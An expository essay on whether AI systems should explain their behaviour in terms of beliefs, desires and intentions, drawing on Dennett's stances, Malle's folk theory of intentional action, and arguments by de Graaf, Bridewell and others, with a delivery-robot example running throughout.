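# Whether AI must explain itself in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions for people to trust it and work with it

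## Explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states of mind. For example, a woman runs for a bus because she wants to get to work on time and believes that a later bus would make her late. People give and follow such explanations without training. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether machines should explain themselves in the same way. Some think people will trust a machine wrongly and work with it badly unless its behaviour and explanations fit this practice. Others think the fit is optional, burdensome or misleading.

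The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* distinguishes three abilities: predicting behaviour, attributing mental states to people, and explaining behaviour by those states. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on explanation, Miller (2017) includes emotions and personality traits, along with beliefs, desires and intentions, among the everyday terms for explaining behaviour. He cautions that folk psychology describes "how we think we think", not how the mind works. So when people explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs, as they often do, that doesn't show whether the robot has any.

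Philosophers call a mental state intentional when it is about something. The belief that a door is locked is about the door, and the wish to get through it is about getting through. A mental state can be about something that does not exist, as when a child wants to meet Father Christmas. The literature uses "intentional" in this sense in the terms "intentional state" and "intentional stance", but in its ordinary sense of "on purpose" in "intentional action".

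### Three ways to predict a robot

Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel to room 12 of an office building. The short route leads through a door, but the robot rolls up to it, stops, turns back and takes the long corridor instead. Someone watching wants to know why, and perhaps what the robot will do next time.

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed three ways of predicting what a system will do, which he called stances. His example was a chess-playing computer.

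Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from the laws of nature and the state of its parts, such as the charge in the robot's battery, the current in its motors and the grip of its wheels. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* points out that this calculation would be enormous for a chess computer, though possible in principle. Coyne (2023) reports in *Intentional systems* that Dennett thought people mostly take this stance when a thing is not working as it should. For example, physics explains why a wet match fails to light.

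The design stance predicts a system's behaviour from what its makers built it to do. Someone who knows that the robot has a routine for closed doors (stop, remove the door from the map, take the next shortest route) can predict the detour without knowing anything about motors. The prediction holds only as long as the robot works as designed.

When we take the intentional stance, we treat the robot as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We say that it wants to get the parcel to room 12, and that it believes the door is locked and the corridor also leads there. We can then predict that it will take the corridor, without knowing anything about its wiring or program.

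One can take the intentional stance towards almost anything. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* applies it to a thermostat, saying that it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be at 65, and thought that closing a switch was the way to raise it. Bennett contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. A physiological description would probably show nothing that those behaviours have in common, while "it is looking for food" unites them and allows predictions that we couldn't otherwise make. By the same reasoning, talk of belief adds nothing to the design stance if the robot has one fixed response to closed doors. But if it would also wait for someone with a key, try the lift, or come back after lunch, then "it wants to get the parcel to room 12" describes a pattern that a list of routines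 would miss.

Schellen and Wykowska (2019), in *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots*, note that social robots do not fit neatly into any of the three stances. The robots do not have beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense, but engineers may program them to act as if they did. They also distinguish the intentional stance from anthropomorphism, the broader habit of giving human traits of any kind to nonhuman things. For example, calling a robot "cute" is anthropomorphism, while predicting its route from what it wants is taking the intentional stance. They describe a questionnaire with photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot, receiving three coins and looking at them. Respondents choose between two explanations: iCub thinks it deserves more, or iCub is counting. The questionnaire treats counting as the mechanical answer, but people also count on purpose, so the two answers do not separate the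 stances as clearly as the scoring implies.

### When people call an act intentional

Dennett's stances concern prediction. What people actually say when someone asks them "why?" is a question for psychology, and the most detailed answer comes from the social psychologist Bertram Malle. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, argues that people begin by sorting behaviour into intentional and unintentional, and that everything else about the explanation depends on this. Five conditions define the everyday concept. An agent acts intentionally if it

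- has a desire for some outcome (the parcel in room 12),
- believes that the action will lead to it (the corridor goes there),
- intends to perform the action (to take the corridor),
- has the skill to perform it (it can steer down a corridor reliably), and
- is aware of carrying out the intention while acting.

The last condition is the hardest to apply to the robot. It could mean that the robot keeps track of its own progress along the planned route, or it could mean something only a conscious being can have.

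The list came out of experiments by Malle and Joshua Knobe, which *People's Folk Theory of Behavior* (Malle, 1997) summarises. In the first study, people judged whether each of 20 described behaviours was intentional. They agreed almost perfectly (an agreement coefficient of 0.99), whether or not the instructions included a definition. In the second, people said what it means to do something intentionally, and they reliably mentioned desire, belief, intention and awareness. Skill emerged only in the third, which concerned a man who flips a penny and gets heads. People said that he had made it land on heads intentionally only if there was enough evidence that he had learned how to do so. If he lacked the skill, they would still grant that he intended to get heads.

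*Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the first study twice, with 46 and then 817 participants. Both replications again found high agreement and no evidence that a definition changed the ratings. These results support the claim that people share a concept of intentional action, but they do not retest the five conditions.

A well-known complication comes from Knobe, who told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and says he does not care at all about its effect on the environment. According to Miller, when the programme harmed the environment, 82 per cent said that the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, only 23 per cent said that he had helped intentionally, although his desires and beliefs are alike in the two stories. Knobe and Malle had earlier concluded that people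 count an effect as intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about, a conclusion Knobe has since called "too hasty". Whether people approve of the outcome also seems to matter, and no item on the list covers that.

In daily life, hardly anyone works through five conditions to judge whether an action is intentional. *Three Puzzles of Mindreading* (Malle, 2005) lists cues that even infants respond to, such as smooth and controlled movement (walking down stairs rather than falling down them), the direction of gaze, and a satisfied "there!" or a dismayed "oops" at the end. Another cue is equifinality, where an agent whose first path fails tries a different path to the same goal. Miller illustrates it with an example from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he will climb it or knock it down, whereas iron filings separated from a magnet by a wall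 will just stop there. The robot's detour has the same form as Romeo's behaviour, so an onlooker is likely to take it as intentional before hearing any explanation. But the onlooker learns only that some desire and some beliefs were at work, not which ones.

Malle also distinguishes desire from intention, though people often don't in ordinary speech. People can desire anything, including someone else's action, but they can intend only their own actions. They reason from desires to intentions, and an intention carries a commitment to act. In these terms, the robot may want the door to be open, but it can intend only something it does itself, such as driving somewhere.

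### Causes, reasons, histories and enabling factors

*F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior* (Malle, 2000) describes a three-step procedure for researchers to sort the explanations people give. The robot can follow all three steps.

The researcher first asks whether the explainer sees the behaviour as intentional. If not, the explanation is a cause explanation, such as "It turned back because a wheel slipped on a wet patch." Causes of this kind work mechanically, without any choice by the agent, and it makes no sense to ask what the behaviour was for. The classification depends on the explainer's view of the behaviour, not the researcher's, so researchers can classify what people say about a robot without settling whether it has a mind.

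If the explainer sees the behaviour as intentional, the next question is whether the explanation covers only the action's success or also the intention behind it. "It got to room 12 on time because the corridor was empty" is an enabling factor explanation, which assumes that the robot meant to get there and covers only how it managed to. In Malle's human example, Phoebe got all her work done because she had a lot of coffee, but the coffee was not why she wanted to finish.

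The last question is whether the agent had the thing cited in mind when it formed the intention. If so, the explanation gives a reason, as in "It took the corridor because the door was locked." If not, the explanation gives the causal history of the reason, meaning whatever led to the agent's beliefs and desires, as in "It took the corridor because the technicians updated its map on Monday." The update may well explain the robot's belief about the door, but the robot did not weigh the update in deciding what to do. Knobe and Malle make the same distinction with Jessie, who punishes her son. She might have thought "my son broke the window; therefore I should punish him", but she would hardly have thought "I am a tyrant; therefore I should punish my son", even if her tyrannical character did lead her to punish him.

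Reason explanations have two features that the other modes lack. They are subjective, in that they cite what the agent took to be true, and rational, in that the cited beliefs and desires must make the action sensible. Because listeners expect both, a speaker can mention one reason and leave out the rest. A listener who hears "the door was locked" infers that the robot had to get to room 12 and that the corridor leads there.

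Most reasons are desires or beliefs. A speaker can state either with a mental verb or without one, and Malle calls the first form marked and the second unmarked.

| Reason | With a mental verb | Without a mental verb |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "It wanted to get to room 12 by noon." | "To get to room 12 by noon." |
| Belief | "It thought the door was locked." | "The door was locked." |

There is a third and less common kind, the valuing ("it likes the corridor"), which speakers almost always state with a verb.

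Including a verb such as "thinks" in an explanation changes what a listener infers. In a small experiment that Malle reported in 1997, students read about a man named Jerry explaining at a party why his girlfriend refused dessert. He says either "she thinks she's been gaining weight" or "she's been gaining weight". Readers rated Jerry as much happier with her weight when he used the verb (a mean of 5.4 against 2.6), presumably because "she thinks" distanced him from her opinion. Similarly, saying that a robot "thought the door was locked" suggests that the door may have been open. Saying "the door was locked" commits the speaker to that fact, but leaves it unclear whether the robot took the lock into account as a reason or the locked door was simply a cause, as it would be if the robot ran into it and bounced off.

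Malle tested the scheme by having one group of students rate how intentional 20 behaviours were and another group explain them. The ratings predicted almost perfectly whether the explainers gave causes or reasons (a correlation of 0.93). Causal histories made up only a tenth of the explanations of intentional behaviour. He then tested whether the type of explanation affects how intentional a behaviour seems, using two ambiguous cases, Anne driving above the speed limit and Vince interrupting his mother. Readers judged the behaviour intentional when they were given a reason for it and unintentional when they were given a cause. Two cases are limited evidence, but if the effect holds for machines, giving a reason for a robot's detour also encourages people to see it as deliberate.

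Malle also found that people cite more desires and fewer beliefs when explaining others' behaviour than when explaining their own, probably because a desire is easier to guess from the action. An onlooker in the corridor can work out that the robot is trying to deliver something, but would find it harder to tell that the robot believed the door was locked. An explanation from the robot would therefore add most by stating such beliefs.

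Other researchers classify explanations of behaviour differently. Andrews (2007), in *It's in your nature*, argues that people explain and predict a good deal of behaviour, including some intentional action, without attributing mental states. On her view, "he is generous" is not shorthand for a set of beliefs and desires. Malle classes such explanations as causal histories, but he treats reasons as the default for intentional action. *How people explain their own and others' behavior* (2015) proposes seven categories, among them goals, dispositions and temporary states such as emotions, each of which can be either what needs explaining or the explanation. Neither account denies that people use beliefs and desires to explain behaviour, but they dispute how much of everyday explanation depends on them, which bears on how much a machine's explanations would lose by leaving them out.

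### Purposes and mechanisms

A teleological explanation explains something by its purpose or goal. It is broader than a reason explanation because it need not mention a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) describes two stages. In the first, the explanation connects a behaviour, the future state that is its goal, and the circumstances that make the behaviour a sensible way to reach it. For example, the door was locked, so the robot took the corridor to get to room 12. In the second, the explainer attributes to the agent a desire for the goal and beliefs about the circumstances.

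The wording of an explanation often doesn't show which of the two the speaker has in mind. In Malle's scheme, "to get to room 12" counts as an unmarked desire, but a speaker could say it of the robot without thinking of it as having a mind, just as people say a thermostat switches on to warm the room. The difference shows when the agent is wrong. If the door was open and the robot misread it as locked, a speaker can't explain the detour by saying "the door was locked", only by saying "it thought the door was locked".

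A mechanistic explanation cites prior causes and the way the system works. A mechanistic explanation of the robot's detour might be that the door sensor returned the value for "locked", the route planner deleted that door from the map, and the shortest remaining path ran down the corridor. Unlike Malle's cause explanation, which people give for behaviour they regard as unintentional, a mechanistic explanation can cover a detour that an onlooker regards as deliberate. People seldom look for the mechanism behind behaviour they regard as deliberate because, according to Malle, they assume it is always that reasons lead to an intention, which leads to the action.

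Which kind of explanation is useful depends on the question. Miller expects people to ask about goals more often with a robot that plans search and rescue after a disaster than with a program that sorts images, but some questions about why the robot did one thing rather than another would need an answer about its planning algorithm. Reasons also help people change behaviour, which Malle and Knobe (2001) count among the uses of folk psychology. The usual way to change an intentional action is to change the reasons for it. If a robot says "I thought the door was locked", a person can tell it that the door is unlocked.

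### Trust, reliance and the three kinds of match

AI researchers began studying explanation largely because of trust. According to Miller, the field's working hypothesis is that people will trust a system more readily if they understand it better. Trust here means expecting the machine to do what one needs and being willing to depend on it. Reliance is whether a person accepts, checks or overrides the machine's advice or action. A person's reliance may not match their trust. An office worker may say she trusts the delivery robot but still walk behind it whenever it carries an important parcel, and another may distrust it but use it because nobody else is free.

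Trust calibration means matching a person's trust to the machine's reliability, either overall or case by case. Suppose the robot is right about 95 doors in 100, but about only half of the glass ones. A person who expects it to be right 95 per cent of the time has calibrated her trust overall, but she will trust it far too much at a glass door. An explanation helps if it lets her tell the doubtful cases from the others, but if it only makes her more confident in every case, her calibration gets worse.

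When people say that a machine should fit folk psychology, they can mean different things. A match in wording requires only that the machine's explanations use the vocabulary of beliefs, desires and intentions, as in "I thought the door was locked." A match in behaviour requires the machine to act as people expect of an agent with those beliefs and intentions. A robot that believes a door is locked should not try it again a minute later on another errand, and it should go back to the short route through that door once it learns that someone has unlocked it. People test one another's reasons in the same way. In Malle's example, Anne claims that she went to the kitchen to get water for Ben's plants, and Ben can object that she has never cared for his plants, that the plants are not dry, or that it is four in the morning.

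A match in mechanism requires that something inside the machine has the effect that the stated belief or intention is supposed to have. In the robot, this could be a stored entry, "door locked", that the route planner uses, so that changing the entry would change the route. An explanation can mention this entry without being faithful, that is, without reporting what produced the behaviour. For example, the robot may have turned back because its battery was low and there is a charger in the corridor, not because of the entry about the door.

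A robot can match in some of the three ways and not in others. If engineers had the robot play a recorded "I thought the door was locked" at every detour, it would match only in wording. A robot that plans its route from the stored entry but displays only an error code matches in mechanism but not in wording. A robot can also match in all three ways when dealing with doors and in none when dealing with lifts.

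## The argument that AI must fit ordinary expectations of minds

Supporters of making AI fit folk psychology expect people to go on attributing beliefs and intentions to machines, so they want machines to behave and explain themselves in ways that make those attributions useful. They worry that mistaken attributions can mislead people. Someone who thinks a delivery robot turned back from a door because it believes the door is locked will use that belief to predict what it does next. If the robot has nothing like a belief about the door, her prediction may fail, and she may trust the robot where she shouldn't.

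### Explanations in familiar terms

In *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)* (2017), Maartje de Graaf, a researcher in human-robot interaction, and Bertram Malle argue that people will regard most autonomous systems as intentional agents and explain their behavior as they explain other people's. They argue that people will also expect the systems to explain themselves in the same terms. They call part of this a hypothesis.

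In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf restate the proposal that a robot should explain its intentional actions by giving its reasons, in terms of beliefs and desires. The delivery robot would say "I thought the door was locked" instead of displaying a decision tree, which may help engineers check the software but not help the person waiting for the parcel. The robot would also need to tell its intentional actions from its accidents, and to explain accidents by their causes rather than by reasons. If it skidded on a wet floor and then said that it had wanted to be nearer the wall, it would mislead people even though its wording was familiar.

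Supporters of this argument expect people to misread robots less if robots fit ordinary expectations of minds. According to Thellman and de Graaf, people who misunderstand how a robot works blame it unfairly, trust it to do things it can't do and collaborate with it badly.

They also list problems that the familiar language of beliefs and desires would not solve. A robot perceives the world differently from a person, so it has to describe the door in terms a listener can recognise, rather than by map coordinates. The language gives an answer its form, but the robot still has to choose what to mention, because nobody wants to hear every belief, goal and rejected action it kept track of. A person who asks why it took the corridor often means "why didn't you use the door?", and the robot has to recognise that unstated alternative.

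### Machines with too many functions to learn

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Bridewell (2022) is more concerned with how machines behave than with how they explain their behavior. He begins by observing that people find the voice assistants Siri and Alexa intriguing at first but soon frustrating. He attributes some of the frustration to a mismatch between what folk psychology leads people to expect and what the software can do.

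People can use an ordinary machine by taking the design stance, which means predicting what it will do from how it is designed to work. To use a toaster, you only need to know to put the bread in, press the lever and wait. But Bridewell expects that as machines become general stand-ins for people, they will have too many functions, governed by too many rules, for anyone to learn in everyday use. He expects that people will then have to predict machines from their beliefs and desires, as people predict one another. For example, when the Go champion Lee Sedol played the program AlphaGo, he could not predict its moves from its code, so he could only ask what a rational opponent trying to win would do.

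The intentional stance is useful only if the machine does what an agent with the beliefs and goals people attribute to it would do. So Bridewell concludes that designers have to bring machines closer to folk psychology. He presents this step as an assumption, writing "I assume that easing human-machine collaboration requires closing the gap" between machines' behaviour and people's expectations. He sets out what would follow from this assumption but does not test it.

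He offers some evidence that people hold on to such expectations, including the case of a Google engineer who lost his job after saying publicly that the company's chatbot was sentient. But this is only one person, and believing that a program has feelings is different from predicting its behavior from its goals. The frustration with voice assistants is also hard to interpret, because someone whose assistant sets the wrong alarm would be just as annoyed if she thought of it as a clock.

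The claim that the design stance will become unmanageable is also open to objection. Few people know more than a fraction of what their phones can do, yet they get by with a rough idea of the functions they use. Similarly, an office worker could learn that the delivery robot treats every closed door as locked and never asks for help, and then predict much of what it does without attributing beliefs to it. Bridewell's argument is stronger for a machine that people ask to do something new every day, because they have no chance to learn how it usually behaves.

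A more recent paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), reaches a similar view by comparing AI systems with humans. We can describe a person as a biophysical system of firing neurons, but to explain why she votes or keeps a promise, we have to describe her as an agent. Computational systems can also be described at several levels, and an explanation at the level of the algorithm may be as hard to follow as one at the level of neurons. The paper suggests that wanting explainable AI may give us a reason to design systems we can understand as agents. The comparison shows why an explanation should be at a higher level than the algorithm, but not that the higher level must be intentional. For example, "It takes the shortest route that has no closed doors" explains a system's behavior well above the level of code without mentioning beliefs.

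It is also unclear what exactly the machine should fit. Bridewell treats the intentional stance and folk psychology as more or less the same thing, but Datteri (2026) points out that the intentional stance assumes that the system will act rationally on its beliefs and desires. People often don't act rationally. For example, they tend to choose the wrong cards in the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about testing a rule. Philosophers debate whether folk psychology assumes rationality at all. If it doesn't, a perfectly rational robot could still surprise the people around it. People make allowances for a colleague who forgets a parcel after carrying them all morning, but they may not know what allowances to make for a robot.

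### Nine functions of an intention

Bridewell lists nine things that people expect of a single mental state, intention, to show how much a machine would need. He groups them under planning, action and control, and says the list is incomplete.

The three planning functions come from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention stores the result of deliberation, even when the plan is unfinished, as when someone intends to buy rye bread "and maybe something else". The intention commits her to a later action, which lets other people plan around her and gives them grounds to complain if she changes her mind. It also helps her coordinate with her future self. If she has decided to walk to the bakery, she can buy only what she can carry home, but she can already plan to have a sandwich for tomorrow's lunch.

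Bridewell's discussion of action begins with skill and awareness, two of the conditions that Malle and Knobe found in the everyday concept of intentional action. In his example of awareness, Amelia decides to donate her old coat, and her mother packs it in a box without telling her. Amelia takes the box to the donation centre, so she gives the coat away as she intended, but without knowing it. Bridewell avoids the question of consciousness by requiring only that a machine be able to report which intention it is carrying out.

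The last requirement is that the report of an action be clear and true. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe observed that an act can be intentional under one description but not another. A man who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee intended the reaching but not the spill. If he knocked over a cup every time he reached for a book, people would start to doubt his account of what he was doing.

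Bridewell's account of control uses a model by the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, in which intentions work at three levels. Someone decides to get a pen, then picks out a particular pen on the desk, and then moves her hand in a particular way. If the movement fails, she can try another movement, another pen or another plan, but she has to guide and monitor what she is doing. Bridewell's own example is a robot that finds a door it cannot open. We would expect it to look for another way to its goal, perhaps by learning a new skill, making a tool, asking someone nearby or forming a new plan.

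The ninth function is that an intention can have a trigger. A dieter may decide in the morning to skip dessert when she orders dinner, forget about it all day, and remember when she opens the menu.

The table applies the nine functions to the delivery robot, and adds Bridewell's verdict on AlphaGo.

| Group | Function of an intention | Example in the delivery robot | Does AlphaGo have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
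| Planning | Stores the result of deliberation | It remembers that it chose the corridor | Not obviously |
| Planning | Commits the agent to a future action | It keeps to a promise to arrive by noon | Not obviously |
| Planning | Coordinates with the agent's future self | It declines a second errand that would make it late | Not obviously |
| Action | Assumes the skill to carry it out | It can steer reliably down a corridor | Yes |
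| Action | Assumes that the agent can report it | It can say that it is on its way to room 12 | Yes |
| Action | Requires a clear and true report | It does not say "delivering" when it is going to recharge | Yes, in a limited sense |
| Control | Works at several levels | It connects "deliver the parcel" to a route and to wheel movements | Not obviously |
| Control | Guides and monitors the action | It notices that the corridor is blocked and replans | Not obviously |
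| Control | Can have a trigger | It plans to use the short route when someone unlocks the door | Not obviously |

### What AlphaGo and BDI agents lack

Bridewell credits AlphaGo with the skill to play Go and accepts that it acts only under the description of making moves in that game. AlphaGo can also report what it is doing, but only because placing a stone and reporting the move are the same event. Any program that prints its output would pass this test, so passing shows very little about whether a machine could tell someone its intentions.

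Bridewell finds no obvious match in AlphaGo under planning or control. AlphaGo commits only to its current move, and no result of its deliberation carries over to later moves. It looks many moves ahead before placing a stone, but it does not commit to a line of play. A human player may spend ten moves building up one side of the board because she decided to earlier, and her opponent can try to work out her plan. On Bridewell's account, AlphaGo has no such plan to discover.

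Bridewell calls this analysis brief and informal. He accepts its implication that AlphaGo, which beat its human challengers without most of the nine functions, did not need them for its purpose. He thinks a program would need more of them if it played many different games and had to answer questions such as "Why did you place that piece?" by describing its deliberation. So the argument applies to machines that work with people and answer to them, but not to many other useful machines.

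BDI agents, which AI researchers developed decades ago, are programs with explicit data structures called beliefs, desires and intentions. Bridewell complains that these terms mean less in the programs than in everyday life. BDI frameworks define the three states formally and guarantee certain kinds of rational behaviour, but a theory of how an agent should behave does not describe how people behave. If you know a person's plans, you can predict which objects and events will matter to her. Someone on her way to room 12 would notice a sign saying that room 12 has moved upstairs. A BDI robot with the same intention stored might roll straight past the sign, because nothing connects its intention to what it attends to.

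Bridewell makes the same point about belief with the toaster. Suppose a program represents a belief that the toaster is plugged in, an expectation of toast, and surprise when the bread comes out white. It captures one thing that beliefs do, but not how strongly someone holds a belief, how the belief affects her mood, or what else it gives her reason to think. Bridewell considers it premature to say that such a program has beliefs in the everyday sense. He does not show that these omissions harm users, though, and people may need a delivery robot to have only a limited belief of this kind about the door.

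### Building a model in order to reject it

If nobody has a complete list of what intentions do, researchers can't build one to a specification. Bridewell proposes that they use what he calls the apophatic method, which he first developed with Alistair Isaac for the study of consciousness. The word comes from theology, where an apophatic description of God says only what God is not. The method has five steps:

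1. Choose a mental state, such as intention, and list some functions that it serves.
2. Build a model that has those functions.
3. Check that the model really has them.
4. Reject the model as insufficient.
5. Ask what is missing, add that function to the list, and start again.

The fourth step is unusual because the researcher rejects a model that has just passed its own test. Bridewell wants to prevent a familiar mistake in AI, which is to pick one sign of intelligence, such as winning at chess, build a program that shows it, and announce that the program is intelligent. Under his method, researchers might build a delivery robot that stores its chosen route, confirm that it does, and then ask why people still wouldn't say that it intends to go to room 12. If the robot drops the errand whenever a new request comes in, they would add commitment to the list. In the next round, they might find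 that it never detects when it has failed.

The process may never end, and the method has no rule for when a machine is good enough. Bridewell deals with this by tying the functions to the task, since any one system may need only some of them. Users would expect a program that only draws up plans to store the results of its deliberation, but they would expect a robot that also carries out its plans to stick to them. He recommends that researchers work with users to find out what they need, and he suggests test scenarios modelled on those for self-driving cars. A report for the American road safety agency, for example, divides parking into navigating the car park, finding a space and making the manoeuvre. But he admits that "Parking is not believing". Anyone can see whether a car is inside the lines, but there is no comparable check for whether a machine holds a belief properly.

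A larger difficulty is that each round brings the model closer to the everyday concept of intention but does not necessarily make the robot easier to work with. Researchers could add a seventh or eighth function and find that people rely on the robot exactly as before. To learn whether the additions help, they would have to test people with the robot after each round, and the five steps do not include such tests.

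### Wording, behaviour and mechanism

De Graaf and Malle mainly want robots to word their explanations as people expect, although a robot needs more than a set of recorded phrases to tell its deliberate acts from its accidents. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) also want agents to present their decisions in terms of familiar beliefs, goals and activities, but they explicitly say that an agent need not store its information in that form. They do require the agent to keep a record of the options it considered and its reasons for choosing between them. A robot could keep this record as numbers and translate it into "I thought the door was locked" when someone asks.

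Bridewell wants AI to match ordinary expectations of minds in behaviour and, to a large extent, in mechanism. When researchers claim that their system has beliefs or intentions, he wants them to name the functions these serve in the system and explain why those functions are enough for the task. *Can AI systems have free will?* also addresses more than how AI is described, since it considers designing systems that qualify as intentional agents.

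The two demands can conflict. When the delivery robot says "I thought the door was locked", people may expect it to do everything else that a thinking being would, such as remember the door tomorrow, tell the other robots, and try the handle if someone says that it is open. If it does none of these things, the familiar wording has made people's predictions worse. Bridewell sees this danger in writing about AlphaGo, where words such as "discover" and "understand" hid how little was being explained. Adopting de Graaf and Malle's proposal without Bridewell's could therefore widen the gap he wants to close.

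### Changing the machine or changing what people expect

When a machine doesn't behave as people expect, designers can change the machine to match those expectations or help people learn what it does. If people assume that a delivery robot will ask for help at a locked door, engineers can program it to ask, or someone can put a label on it that reads "I can't ask for help".

Bridewell concentrates on the machine, but he also wants researchers to agree on levels of functionality so that people can adjust their expectations to a system's abilities. Papagni's dissertation, *Explainable artificial agents* (2022), focuses more on the human side. Papagni considers it ethically acceptable for people to attribute intentions to artificial agents as long as it is plain that the agents are artificial. The agent's explanations should then help people interpret it in whichever way best suits the situation.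 On this view, a good explanation might sometimes lead a person away from explaining the agent's behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, for example by telling her that a sensor failed.

An experiment reported by Thellman and de Graaf shows why it matters which mental states people attribute to a robot. In the experiment, 155 people saw a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, watching a ball under a blue cup. While Pepper looked away, a person moved the ball under a red cup to deceive it. Nineteen per cent of participants explained Pepper's behaviour by a belief about being deceived. This is a second-order belief, a belief about someone's mental state, and the researchers think robots generally don't have such beliefs. These participants were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a negotiation task.

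Roughly one person in five credited the robot with more ability than it had. The link with the negotiation is only a correlation, because the researchers did not decide who would attribute the belief, and people who readily see suspicion in a robot may also bargain differently. Engineers could give robots some ability to reason about other minds, but this would be difficult. A robot could also say, "I did not see anyone move the ball, and I can't tell when someone is trying to trick me." Thellman and de Graaf recommend explanations or other interventions to help people attribute mental states correctly, which would change people's expectations without changing the robot's abilities.

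Expectations may be hard to change if they come mostly from the observer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI systems as human, notes that people attribute intentions even to very simple things that move in the right way. It also cites the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA, an early chatbot, but that nothing in a conversation with a large language model dispels it. A warning label might do little to weaken that impression. Making the machine more capable might not help either. If people attribute mental states because of their own dispositions, a more capable robot may lead them to expect still more, and the gap between their expectations and its abilities could stay as wide as it was.

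### The premises, and what would refute them

Neither de Graaf and Malle nor Bridewell sets out the full argument step by step. Put together, their claims need six premises:

1. People regard many machines as intentional agents and explain their behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. (Empirical)
2. As machines become more general, people can no longer manage with the design stance in everyday use. (Empirical, and partly a forecast)
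3. People expect or prefer machines to explain themselves in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. (Empirical)
4. When a machine does not fit these expectations, people trust it wrongly and work with it badly. (Empirical)
5. Making the machine fit solves the problem, and cheaper remedies do not solve it as well. (Empirical)
6. The improvement is worth what it costs. (A value judgement)

If all six premises are true, designers should make machines that fit folk psychology. De Graaf and Malle supply the premises about how people explain machines and what explanations they expect to hear. Bridewell supplies the premise about the design stance, and he explicitly assumes that a mismatch causes harm and needs to be corrected.

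The argument depends on inferring what people prefer from what they do, and what they need from what they prefer, but neither inference is automatic. People say that a car "doesn't want to start", but they would still rather hear from the mechanic that the battery is flat. A preference also doesn't establish a need, since someone may like a short, confident explanation and be worse at spotting the machine's mistakes after hearing it.

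Researchers do not always distinguish between the three. Thellman and de Graaf write that because people explain robots in folk-psychological terms, "it stands to reason" that they will be comfortable when robots use those terms too. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that explanations must use this language to create the understanding and trust that people seek. Bridewell says that de Graaf and Malle argue that people need explanations in folk-psychological terms to calibrate their trust accurately, and cites *Why is my robot behaving like that?* by Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016) in support. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) describes a system that explains how it infers someone's goal. It cites de Graaf and Malle when stating without qualification that people "expect explanations from these agents using the same conceptual framework", and does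 not mention that this idea began partly as a hypothesis.

Each empirical premise could be false. The claim that people regard machines as intentional agents would fail if most people, when asked why a robot turned back, talked about sensors and programming. It would also be doubtful if they used words like "thinks" only as a figure of speech. Researchers could test whether people mean such words literally by having the robot act against a belief they had just ascribed to it and seeing whether anyone was surprised.

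Researchers could test whether the design stance becomes unmanageable by giving one group a page of plain facts about what a general-purpose robot can and can't do, and teaching another group to reason from the robot's goals and beliefs. Langley and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, which is how well people can predict the agent in new situations after dealing with it. If the group given the facts did as well or better across many unfamiliar tasks, the premise would be wrong for that kind of machine.

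The premise that people prefer reasons is easier to test, as long as the explanations being compared contain the same information. "I thought the door was locked" can fairly be compared with "the door sensor returned the value for locked", but "I wanted to help" can't fairly be compared with a page of code. The premise would fail if people chose the mechanistic version or had no preference.

To test whether a mismatch does harm, an experimenter would need two equally reliable robots, one that behaves as people expect given its stated beliefs and one that doesn't. If their reliability differed, the experimenter could easily mistake annoyance at a robot's errors for a reaction to its unexpected behavior. If people accepted good decisions and overrode bad ones equally often with both robots, the mismatch would have done no harm.

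The premise that designers need to change the machine is the hardest to establish, because it requires showing that no other remedy would work as well. If half an hour of practice with the delivery robot, or a notice about closed doors, improved people's reliance on it as much as an expensive redesign did, the argument would fail at this premise even if all the earlier ones were true.

No experiment could settle whether the improvement is worth its cost. A hospital might pay more for a robot if its nurses then knew when to overrule it. A warehouse where only trained engineers go near the robots might reasonably keep the error codes.

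## Philosophical positions on whether the match is needed

People want explanations from machines for different purposes. A prisoner may want to know whether she has grounds to appeal against a parole decision, an engineer wants to find a fault, and a patient may only want to feel at ease with the robot that brings her medicine. Philosophers and computer scientists who disagree about whether explanations should fit folk psychology often have different purposes in mind.

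### Judging whether a decision is justified

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, considers people who need to judge whether a machine's decision was justified, perhaps because they want to challenge it. He focuses on neural networks, programs that learn statistical patterns from examples and store them as a very large set of numbers. Engineers can inspect every calculation a network makes, but this doesn't tell them why it decided as it did. Researchers therefore often explain the network's decisions using a simpler model that imitates them. Critics object that these explanations are incomplete and don't accurately reflect what the network computes.

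He replies that an explanation is often good enough for judging a decision if it is structured roughly like an explanation by beliefs and desires, and if it tracks the network's behaviour closely enough for people to predict its decisions in new cases much better than chance.

His main example is a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" are the facts staff enter about a prisoner and the generalisations it learned in training. Its "desire" is to assign a score, which he admits is trivial. Suppose the network has learned to rate people as high risk if they are over 21 and their offences score above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness. We can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will get a low risk score. We can also judge such rules. If the network treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, a prisoner could challenge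 her score without knowing anything else about how the network works.

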